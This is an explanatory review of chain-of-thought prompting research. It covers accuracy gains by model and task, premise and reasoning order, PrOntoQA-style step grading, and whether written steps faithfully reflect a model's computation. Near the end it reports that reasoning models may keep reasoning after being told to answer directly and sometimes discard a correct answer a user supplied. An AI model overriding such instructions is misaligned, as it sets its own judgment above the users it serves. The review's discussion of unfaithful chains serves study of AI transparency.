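# Chain-of-thought prompting: accuracy, order of reasoning, and whether the written steps reflect the computation

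## What chain-of-thought prompting is

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a chain for short. A user can ask for them in a single sentence, show the model a few solved problems with the steps written out, or spell out a procedure. The technique spread in 2022. Most current models write a chain without such prompting because their developers trained them to, so results from the first few years should be cited with their dates.

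### Text one token at a time

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) writes this as p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth word given all the words before it. To produce a passage, the software picks one token (often the most probable), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the prediction again on the longer sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer design behind most current language models, describes the same loop, in which the model takes in the symbols it has already generated at every step.

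Written steps can affect an answer because they become part of the model's input before it produces the answer. A model that answers directly draws the answer a from p(a | q), where q is the question. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first draws a chain of steps z from p(z | q), and then draws a from p(a | q, z). It can copy a result from the chain, such as the 11 in "5 + 6 = 11", but it can also copy a mistake. The expression p(a | q, z) doesn't show how much the model uses z, because it would also hold for a model that ignored the chain and based its answer on the question alone.

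### The prompt forms

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the standard terms for prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, which was as many as GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens could hold. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same in all three cases. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes a task from its training.

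The usual baseline is direct answering, in which the model gives an answer without writing any steps. To get this with a few-shot prompt, the experimenter pairs each example question with only its answer, and the model continues in the same format.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made one change to that baseline by adding a chain of thought between the question and the answer in every example. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The direct prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps before it: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts then pose a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Given the direct prompt, the model answers 27. Given the chain-of-thought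 prompt, it writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of math problems. For the fifth, which was multiple choice, they took four examples from its training data. Accuracy on the harder sets rose steeply in the largest models. They preferred the term "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after the answer. The order matters because a model produces text in order, so words that come after an answer cannot have influenced it.

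The drawback of this method is that someone has to write a new prompt for each new kind of task (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and used one sentence, "Let's think step by step", for every task. This also raised accuracy on arithmetic a great deal. In the original template, the sentence comes after the "A:" that opens the answer, so the model is continuing an answer that already begins that way, although people usually describe the sentence as an instruction.

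Without examples, nothing shows the model what form its answer should take, and a free-running chain may never state the answer in a form that a program can score. Kojima and colleagues therefore called the model twice:

1. The first call contains the question and "Let's think step by step". The model writes a chain.
2. The second call contains all of that text, chain included, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence.

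A simple program then takes the first text in the completion that fits the expected format. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

The closing phrase can have a large effect on measured accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answering scored 12.7% when Kojima and colleagues used a phrase matched to the answer format and 54.3% when they used a plain "The answer is". Some of the errors a study attributes to reasoning may therefore come from how the answer was extracted.

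### Models that write a chain unasked

By 2024 the prompts were becoming unnecessary. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave several models the same kind of logic problem with no instructions. In December 2023 GPT-4 replied with 1.8 tokens on average, in effect "True" or "False". In August 2024 its successor GPT-4o averaged 300 tokens, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged 316. They concluded that the developers had either trained the models to write chains or added a hidden instruction. The hidden instruction that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did include a line about thinking through math and logic problems step by step, but the one for Claude 3 Opus did not, so training is the likelier cause for Opus. Either way, a bare question no longer guaranteed a direct answer, so comparisons that used it as a baseline became much less informative.

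Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain before answering. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its o1 model, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, describes such training as teaching the model to use its chain productively, and reports that o1 did better the longer it spent on a problem. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison called the new models a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick.

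DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out one such procedure in full. The Chinese company first trained a model called R1-Zero. A template told the model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. For each question the software sampled 16 responses and gave each a reward, rᵢ, made up in equal parts of a score for a correct final answer and a score for keeping to the format. It then computed how far each response stood above or below its group:

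Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training made responses with positive A more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how far one update could move the model. Although the steps themselves were not scored, the chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and came to include passages that checked and revised earlier ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

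R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began training with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a reward for the share of the chain's words that were in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also added a reward for harmlessness that covered both the chain and the answer. R1's chains look the way they do partly because DeepSeek trained the model to write them that way, which is a reason for caution in reading them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

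### A small logic problem

Arithmetic problems mix reasoning with calculation and with knowledge of the world. Logic problems about invented creatures are cleaner, and one small example can carry most of the ideas:

- Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- Every tumpus is a lorpus.
- Every tumpus is a dumpus.
- No lorpus is red.
- Max is a wumpus.

Is Max red?

This problem is in the style of the PrOntoQA dataset from Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022). A model has no stored knowledge of wumpuses, so it cannot recall the answer.

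"Max is a wumpus" is a fact, because it concerns a named individual. The other four premises are rules, which connect one class or property to another. *Modus ponens* applies a rule to a fact to get a new fact. If everything that is f is also g, and a is f, then a is g. Formally, ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) and f(a) together imply g(a). "No lorpus is red" has the same form, with "not red" as g. Each application of a rule is called a hop. The Max problem needs three hops, and "every tumpus is a dumpus" is a distractor, a premise that the proof does not need.

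**Forward reasoning** starts from the facts. Max is a wumpus, so Max is a tumpus. Max is a tumpus, so Max is a lorpus. Max is a lorpus, so Max is not red. A reasoner that applies every rule it can will also derive that Max is a dumpus, which is true but doesn't help reach the conclusion.

**Backward reasoning** starts from the question of whether Max is red. The only rule about being red is "no lorpus is red", so showing that Max is a lorpus would settle it. Max is a lorpus if he is a tumpus, and he is a tumpus if he is a wumpus. The premises state that he is a wumpus, so he is not red. The search never considers dumpuses. The rule about lorpuses can only show that Max is *not* red, so if the search had failed to show that he is a lorpus, the right conclusion would have been that the premises do not settle the question. Backward reasoning can also waste effort. If the problem also said that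 every zumpus is a lorpus, a reasoner might first check whether Max is a zumpus, find nothing, and have to go back.

**The magic-set method**, which comes from 1980s database research, combines the two directions. A backward pass first collects everything that could be relevant to the question. It starts from "red" and works back to lorpuses, then tumpuses, then wumpuses, keeping three rules and discarding the one about dumpuses. A forward pass through those three rules then goes from wumpus to tumpus to lorpus to not red, without a detour.

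In *Steamroller Problems*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) turned all three procedures into prompts. They borrowed the procedures from automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. Each prompt defines facts and rules, then lists the steps to follow. With the problem included, a prompt is about 440 to 510 tokens long, compared with about 110 for the problem alone. On a problem as small as Max's, the magic-set method saves only one step. McGinness and Baumgartner note that in theorem proving, the choice of strategy starts to matter only when problems reach a certain size.

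A model could also solve the Max problem with a shortcut. The word "red" occurs in only one premise, which begins with "no", so the model could find "red" and copy the negation. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, could label their problems true or false almost perfectly when there were no distractors, and they pointed to this kind of shortcut as an explanation. To counter it, they added a distractor that attaches the opposite property to an unrelated class, such as "every yumpus is red". A distractor like "every tumpus is a dumpus" instead adds a line of inference that a reasoner might follow by mistake.

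### Two words with two meanings

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" each have two meanings in this literature. McGinness and Baumgartner use them for backward and forward reasoning, respectively. Saparov and He use them for the order in which a problem lists its premises. They build each problem from a tree of classes and write out the rules starting from either the top or the bottom of the tree. Bottom-up order matches the order of the proof, as in the Max problem. In top-down order, the Max problem would start with "no lorpus is red" and list "every wumpus is a tumpus" last. A model can reason bottom-up through a problem that lists its premises top-down, so a finding about one sense doesn't necessarily apply to the other. "Forward" and "backward" are less ambiguous terms for the direction of reasoning, as is "premise order" for the order of the listing.

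The confusion over "faithful", which is used in two senses, matters more. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) call a response faithful when its steps follow the order the prompted strategy requires. A program can check this from the text alone, and "strategy adherence" is a better name for it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the sense that matters for trust, in which an interpretation of a model's output is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation.

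Suppose a model writes out the forward proof about Max, but would have answered "no" whatever it wrote, because it had matched "red" with "no". The chain is unfaithful even though it follows the strategy, every step is valid, and the answer is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explanation. The correctness of the model's answer doesn't show faithfulness either, since a faithful account of a mistake is possible and useful. They expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, so they recommend measuring it by degrees. They were writing before chain-of-thought prompting, largely about methods such as heat maps that mark which input words mattered. A chain of thought is harder to assess because it is also part of the input from which the model produces its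 answer, so it could contribute to the computation and still describe it poorly. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

This report covers three questions. The first is whether writing steps produces more correct answers than answering directly, and on which problems. The second is whether the order of the premises, of the reasoning, or of the steps and the answer matters. The third is whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. This last question is the hardest, and higher accuracy does not settle it, because a model can gain accuracy from writing steps and still omit what determined its answer.

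## Accuracy with and without step-by-step prompts

To test whether written steps help, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once prompting it to write a chain of steps and once prompting it to answer directly. The gain is the percentage of correct answers with a chain minus the percentage without one, in percentage points ("points" from here on).

The gain measures a prompt's effect on a particular model at a particular date. It doesn't show why the chain helped or whether the steps were right, because only the final answer is scored. Wei and colleagues pointed out that this matters most where a guess can succeed. Faulty reasoning rarely produces the right number by luck, but it can easily produce the right "yes" or the right letter. Problems like the one about Max have only two or three possible answers, so a high score on them is weak evidence of good reasoning.

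### Large gains in the models of 2022

In the first experiments, chain-of-thought prompting greatly improved accuracy, mostly in large models. The table gives some of Wei and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights. PaLM and LaMDA are Google models, and the GPT-3 sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Direct (%) | With a chain (%) | Gain |
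|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

With eight worked examples, the largest PaLM model slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model specially trained for such problems and a second model that checked its solutions. The small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and often reached no answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains start to help at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold looks too neat even on their own figures, since chains tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters but raised LaMDA's by only 8 points at 137 billion.

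The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On one-step arithmetic problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-3 did slightly worse with it. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

The largest gains came on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". Step-by-step prompting raised PaLM's accuracy from 7.6% to about 99%. When the examples contained only two-word names, PaLM still scored 63% on four-word names, where direct answering failed. In the other task, the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after some people flipped it and others didn't, and LaMDA's accuracy rose from chance to 99.6%. Wei and colleagues called these "toy tasks"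 because the worked examples already contained the complete procedure, and the model only had to repeat it with new symbols. Results on commonsense questions were less consistent. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, PaLM gained less than 2 points and GPT-3 lost 6.

Wei and colleagues used altered prompts to test simpler explanations for the gains. One was that the chain helps only because it contains the equation to be solved. When LaMDA wrote just an equation before its answer, it scored 5.4% on GSM8K, no better than when it answered directly. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. Going straight to an equation, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) and answered 6. With a full chain, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period and then gave the correct total of 9. On easier problem sets, where the equation follows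 readily from the question, writing only the equation recovered part of the gain.

Chain-of-thought prompting might also help only because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. It scored 6.4%, against 6.5% for direct answering. Extra length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain in these models, though a model trained to use the dots might behave differently. Putting the chain after the answer didn't help on GSM8K either.

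The effect of the exact wording varied by task. Three of the researchers independently wrote chains for the same examples, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with them, all far above the direct score. On the coin task, their chains gave 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. Two of the researchers couldn't write a working prompt for reversing a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

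Kojima and colleagues got gains of similar size from the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone. With it, a version of InstructGPT scored 78.7% on MultiArith, up from 17.7%, and 40.7% on GSM8K, up from 10.4%. Eight examples with written reasoning did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but eight examples with only answers reached just 33.8% and 15.6%. The examples also had to fit the task. Taking them from CommonsenseQA instead lowered few-shot accuracy on MultiArith from 88.2% to 27.0%.

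They tried 16 wordings on MultiArith:

- "Let's think step by step" did best, at 78.7%, and the single word "First," came close, at 77.3%.
- "Let's think" without the rest scored 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" 45.7%.
- "Don't think. Just feel" scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both about the same as no added sentence.

So the sentence had to invite reasoning, and accuracy varied by up to 33 points among sentences that did. Kojima and colleagues also saw gains on tasks closer to logic. When the model had to work out who ends up with which of three objects after a series of swaps, its accuracy rose from 31.3%, roughly the rate of guessing, to 52.4%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by about 4 points. Among the arithmetic errors, they found chains in which the model reached the right answer, kept going, and changed it to a wrong one.

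### Which kinds of task benefit

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three of that year's conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, and sorted the 1,218 comparisons in those papers by type of task.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points on math, and 6.9 points on logical reasoning. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.1% without it and 56.8% with it. Sprague and colleagues did not count this last difference as a success for chain-of-thought prompting, because writing out the steps uses more computation than answering directly. A fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining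 the answers to several prompts.

The logical reasoning category covers deduction from stated rules, as in the Max problem, as well as induction, analogy, syllogisms and logic puzzles. The average gain of 6.9 points could therefore combine a large gain on some of these with none on others. It also pools results from papers that used different models and prompts.

Sprague and colleagues' own experiments avoid the second problem. They ran 14 models on 20 datasets, keeping the prompts as uniform as they could. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Gains were moderate on ContextHub, which wraps formulas of formal logic in everyday language, and on a set of murder mysteries in which the culprit is whoever had the motive, the means and the opportunity. Chain-of-thought prompting made little or no difference on commonsense questions or on questions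 from the American law-school admission test. It also didn't help overall on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several facts, so a problem doesn't necessarily benefit just because it takes several steps. Replacing the instruction with worked examples hardly changed which tasks gained.

Across the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 pairings of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, which collect exam questions from many subjects. Sprague and colleagues divided these questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of MMLU's total gain came from the questions with an equals sign. The method is crude, and because it relies partly on the model's response, a user can't use it to predict which questions will benefit. Still,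 the result suggests that the apparent gain on general knowledge comes mostly from better calculation.

To see where in a solution the gain arises, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first wrote a formal plan, which was a Python program for a math problem or a set of logical formulas for a logic problem. They then compared three ways of getting from the plan to an answer:

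1. The model answers straight from the plan.
2. The model works through the plan step by step.
3. Other software runs the plan, either a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover called Z3.

For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps, and only a small part came from having a plan. In the Max problem, the plan would be the five premises written as formulas, and working through it would be the three hops. Running the plan in other software was more accurate than either of the other methods in most settings, even though Sprague and colleagues counted a plan the software couldn't read as wrong, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions. They describe a chain as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver, which seems fair for the logic results, at least for the models of 2024. A person with a large batch of formal problems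 was better off having the model translate them and a prover solve them.

In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) found that models could not reliably make even one-step deductions without writing out their reasoning, and that asking for an explanation did not always help. They wrote 108 yes-or-no questions about geometric figures, each needing only one conclusion from a few premises, and tested 24 openly available models on four versions of them. One question asks whether, if every triangle is green, every green figure must be a triangle. When answering directly, the best models got about 70% right, and most models were indistinguishable from a baseline of 51%. Adding worked examples that gave only the answers tended to lower accuracy. Asking 22 of the models for a rationale could raise or lower accuracy, depending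 on whether the rationale came before or after the answer.

### Tasks on which a chain lowers accuracy

Sprague and colleagues found many tasks where chain-of-thought prompting made no difference to accuracy. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where it lowers accuracy. They drew on psychology to choose six kinds of task on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and tested models on each.

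Three of the six tasks produced clear losses. In the first, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must decide whether a new string follows them too. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote a chain of thought, where guessing would give 50%. Most other models lost between 2 and 9 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. This 36-point gap is the paper's headline figure, but it compares two different models, because Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's own 23-point loss is better evidence of how writing a chain affects accuracy.

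In the second task, the model had to pick out a person's face from five pictures of people who all fit the same verbal description. All six models tested did worse when prompted to reason step by step, though for one the difference could have been chance. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 51.2%. Such faces are hard to tell apart in words because anything the model is likely to write about one applies equally to the others.

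In the third task, GPT-4o had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in 2.9 passes on average. With chain-of-thought prompting, it needed 12.5 and often failed to finish within the limit of 15. Its accuracy stuck at about eight out of ten, which is what it would get by using the 80% feature alone. A strongly worded instruction to match license plates removed the disadvantage, so the problem was the strategy that the chain led to.

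One of the other three tasks tested logic. The model had to judge whether two sentences, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B", could both be true. People get worse at spotting the contradiction when they first try to explain how the sentences might fit together. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct score, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%, and Claude 3 Opus also lost a few points. The effect on logic varied too much between models for a single number to describe it.

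Liu and colleagues also tested whether their selection method did better than picking tasks at random. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 comparisons in Sprague and colleagues' data, and none had as large an average loss as their own 50 results. The method therefore finds failures efficiently, but its results don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

### What counts as a direct answer

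All of these gains are calculated by subtracting the direct score, which can be misleading in two ways. First, it can be too low for reasons unrelated to reasoning. On StrategyQA, Kojima and colleagues measured a 42-point gain from a chain with one closing phrase and a 2-point loss with the other. The direct score behind the large gain was far below guessing, presumably because many of the replies were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

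In newer models, the usual problem is instead that the direct score is too high, because the model writes a chain of thought when the experimenter thinks it is answering directly. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, first posted in 2022, reports that ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning without being asked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They still solved most of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer.

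Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. To measure how much this mattered, they tested 29 openly available models in three ways. In the first, the model received "Let's think step by step". In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt told the model to give only its final answer. In the third, the forced baseline, they began the model's reply by opening the box for the final answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

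Under the requested baseline, 43% of replies to GSM8K questions ran past 16 tokens, as did 32% of replies on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. On GSM8K, the share ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Ariel and colleagues had another model read a sample of about 2,500 replies, and two people checked a portion of its judgments. Almost none of the short replies contained a reasoning step, while 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard did. When the request didn't mention working, practically every reply on GSM8K was long. When it forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third were still long.

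The effect on the measured gain follows from simple algebra. Let C be accuracy with a chain, F accuracy when the answer is forced, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers score like chains and short ones like forced answers. Requested accuracy is then

R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and the gain over it is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

A model that writes a chain 80% of the time when told not to will therefore gain only a fifth as much over requested answers as over forced ones. Ariel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen4-Max, a commercial model and the most accurate they tested. They ran it with its built-in reasoning switched off. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 79% of its requested answers were long. Its gain over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested ones, compared with a measured gain of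 2.7.

| Qwen4-Max, built-in reasoning off | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 |

The formula is an approximation. It worked well on MATH-500 and less well on GSM8K. It failed on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions where a long reply is often just a long name. On that set, the median gain from a chain of thought was under one point.

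Both columns of the table are correct, but they measure different effects. The first is the one to use when deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, because the model will do much of the reasoning without being asked. The second shows what written steps contribute, although beginning a model's reply and cutting it off can itself change how it answers. Reports that step-by-step prompts have stopped helping are usually about the sentence in the prompt, and shouldn't be taken to show that the steps have stopped mattering.

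This criticism affects some older findings more than others. Wei and colleagues' 2022 baseline used examples with bare answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the 2022 baseline was probably close to a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues told models to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the reply. That is a reasonable safeguard for their own experiments, but it doesn't cover the 110 papers they surveyed. Comparisons between models are the least reliable. Switching the baseline between requested and forced direct answers changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. On MATH-500, the older claim that larger models gain more held in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested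 answers and eight with forced ones.

### Models that already reason

A 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested step-by-step prompting on models of that time, asking each question 25 times. According to Ariel and colleagues, the report found that the prompt helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and made a negligible difference to reasoning models. They point out that the report also got its direct answers by asking for them, so models that reasoned without being asked would have shown smaller gains however useful their steps were.

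Developers have since moved the choice of whether to reason step by step out of the prompt. Ariel and colleagues cite 2026 documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describing flagship models that reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Worked examples may have lost their value too. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 worse, and recommended stating the problem without examples. Developers who still give users some control over reasoning now typically provide it as a setting. *HRBench* (2026) covers three kinds: an on-off switch, as in Kimi-K2.5; levels of effort, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B; and a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, as in Seed-OSS-36B.

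These settings allow a cleaner experiment, in which the model and prompt stay the same and only the reasoning mode changes. Results from 2026 are mixed. On questions about the characters in a string, such as which of several strings is longest, *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on, given one worked example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes. The suggested explanation is that a long chain disrupts the answer's format on tasks the model can already do. If so, part of Qwen's drop in accuracy may come from how it formatted its answers.

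Results on commonsense tasks are similarly mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning helped on questions where the literal reading of a speaker's words is wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes reasoned its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe or intend, longer reasoning was correlated with more failures. Harder questions probably draw longer chains, which could explain the correlation, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens also reduced the failures. This suggests that length itself caused some of them.

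*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on changed accuracy by no more than 2 points when models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. However, each prediction took 3 times as long with Ministral 3, 5 times as long with Gemma 4 and 21 times as long with Qwen 3, partly because the reasoning runs had a larger token allowance.

Recent evidence on logic is thin. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models on six benchmarks. The reasoning models recovered from their errors more than twice as often on the benchmarks that demanded the most reasoning, but the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a set of logical reading questions. Because the two groups differ in training, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model with reasoning turned on and off.

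The switch that turns a model's reasoning on or off is not fully reliable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models may keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, and sometimes discard a correct answer supplied by the user and start again. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models with a reasoning switch, seven of them from the Qwen family. On GSM8K, they measured how much each model gained from switching reasoning on, using two versions of the "off" condition, one that requested a direct answer and one that forced it. In 11 of the 28 pairs of models, changing the "off" condition reversed which model gained more.

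## Checking the written steps against formal proofs

Checking a model's written steps reveals more than scoring its final answer, but checking by hand is slow, and people can disagree about loosely worded steps. Saparov and He addressed this in 2022 by generating their own problems in English simple enough for a program to translate a model's chain of thought back into logic and check each sentence.

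### Building the problems

The program that generates PrOntoQA first creates a random hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, and gives some of them a property, such as "not herbivorous". It then picks a concept at random and states that an individual belongs to it ("Fae is a cat"). Starting from that fact, it applies modus ponens repeatedly, moving up the hierarchy until the proof has the required number of hops. Each problem has exactly one such proof.

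Simple templates turn the hierarchy into premises ("Every cat is a carnivore") and the proof into a chain of short sentences. The question states either the proof's conclusion or its negation, chosen at random, so "true" and "false" are equally likely to be correct. The program also adds a distractor like "every yumpus is red" to prevent the word-matching shortcut.

Saparov and He kept every hierarchy to a single line of concepts, so the forks in a problem come from the properties. After "Fae is a carnivore", for example, a proof can go on to "Fae is not herbivorous" or to "Fae is a mammal", and only one of these leads to the answer. The original dataset has no forks like the one in the Max problem, where every tumpus is both a lorpus and a dumpus.

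The concepts can be fictional (such as wumpuses), real and correctly related, or real but randomly related, as in the premise "All mammals are cats". Comparing results across the three shows how much a model relies on information from its training.

### Grading a chain

The checking program parses each sentence of the chain into a logical formula and tries to derive it from the premises and the earlier steps. It then grades the step in three respects:

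- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules used in the correct proof, which here means modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule of logic. In the Max problem, "every wumpus is a lorpus" is broadly valid, because it joins two rules together without applying either to Max. Anything else is invalid.
- **Atomicity.** An atomic step makes exactly one hop. Going straight from "Max is a wumpus" to "Max is a lorpus" skips the tumpus, so that step is non-atomic.
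- **Utility.** A misleading step starts from the correct proof and arrives at a conclusion outside it. Steps that don't do this count as correct.

A step that is strictly valid, atomic and correct is called canonical. The chain "Max is a wumpus. Max is a tumpus. Max is a lorpus. Max is not red." consists entirely of canonical steps. Here is a chain that wanders off:

| Step | Validity | Atomicity | Utility |
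|---|---|---|---|
| Max is a wumpus. | strictly valid (a premise) | atomic | correct |
| Max is a tumpus. | strictly valid | atomic | correct |
| Max is a dumpus. | strictly valid | atomic | misleading |
| Every dumpus is red. | invalid | – | – |
| Max is red. | invalid | – | – |

The third step is true and properly derived, but the proof goes wrong there because nothing in the premises leads from dumpuses to a color. The proof would still have counted as correct if the model had gone back and written "Max is a lorpus. Max is not red." Saparov and He require only an unbroken path of acceptable steps from the premises to the conclusion, and they ignore any other steps.

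The measures differ in which steps they accept. Strict proof accuracy requires every step on the path to be canonical. Valid proof accuracy, the most lenient measure, also allows skipped hops and broadly valid steps. Two measures in between each allow only one of these.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

In September 2022, Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 problems each on GPT-3 and several versions of InstructGPT. They varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5), the kind of concepts and the order of the premises, and put 8 worked examples in every prompt. Only the most capable model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance, so the main results come from it.

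Most of its individual steps were valid. On 5-hop problems with fictional concepts, 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, and the paper also gives 93.2% as the share of canonical steps, which should be lower if any valid steps were misleading. The decimals are therefore unreliable, but most steps would still be valid if the figures were off by a point or two.

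To find out why some proofs failed, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each. By far the most common was a valid, atomic, misleading step such as "Max is a dumpus". Smaller models were more likely to first go wrong with an invalid step or a skipped hop. Larger models made fewer logical errors and failed mainly by choosing the wrong valid step, which Saparov and He describe as a weakness in proof planning.

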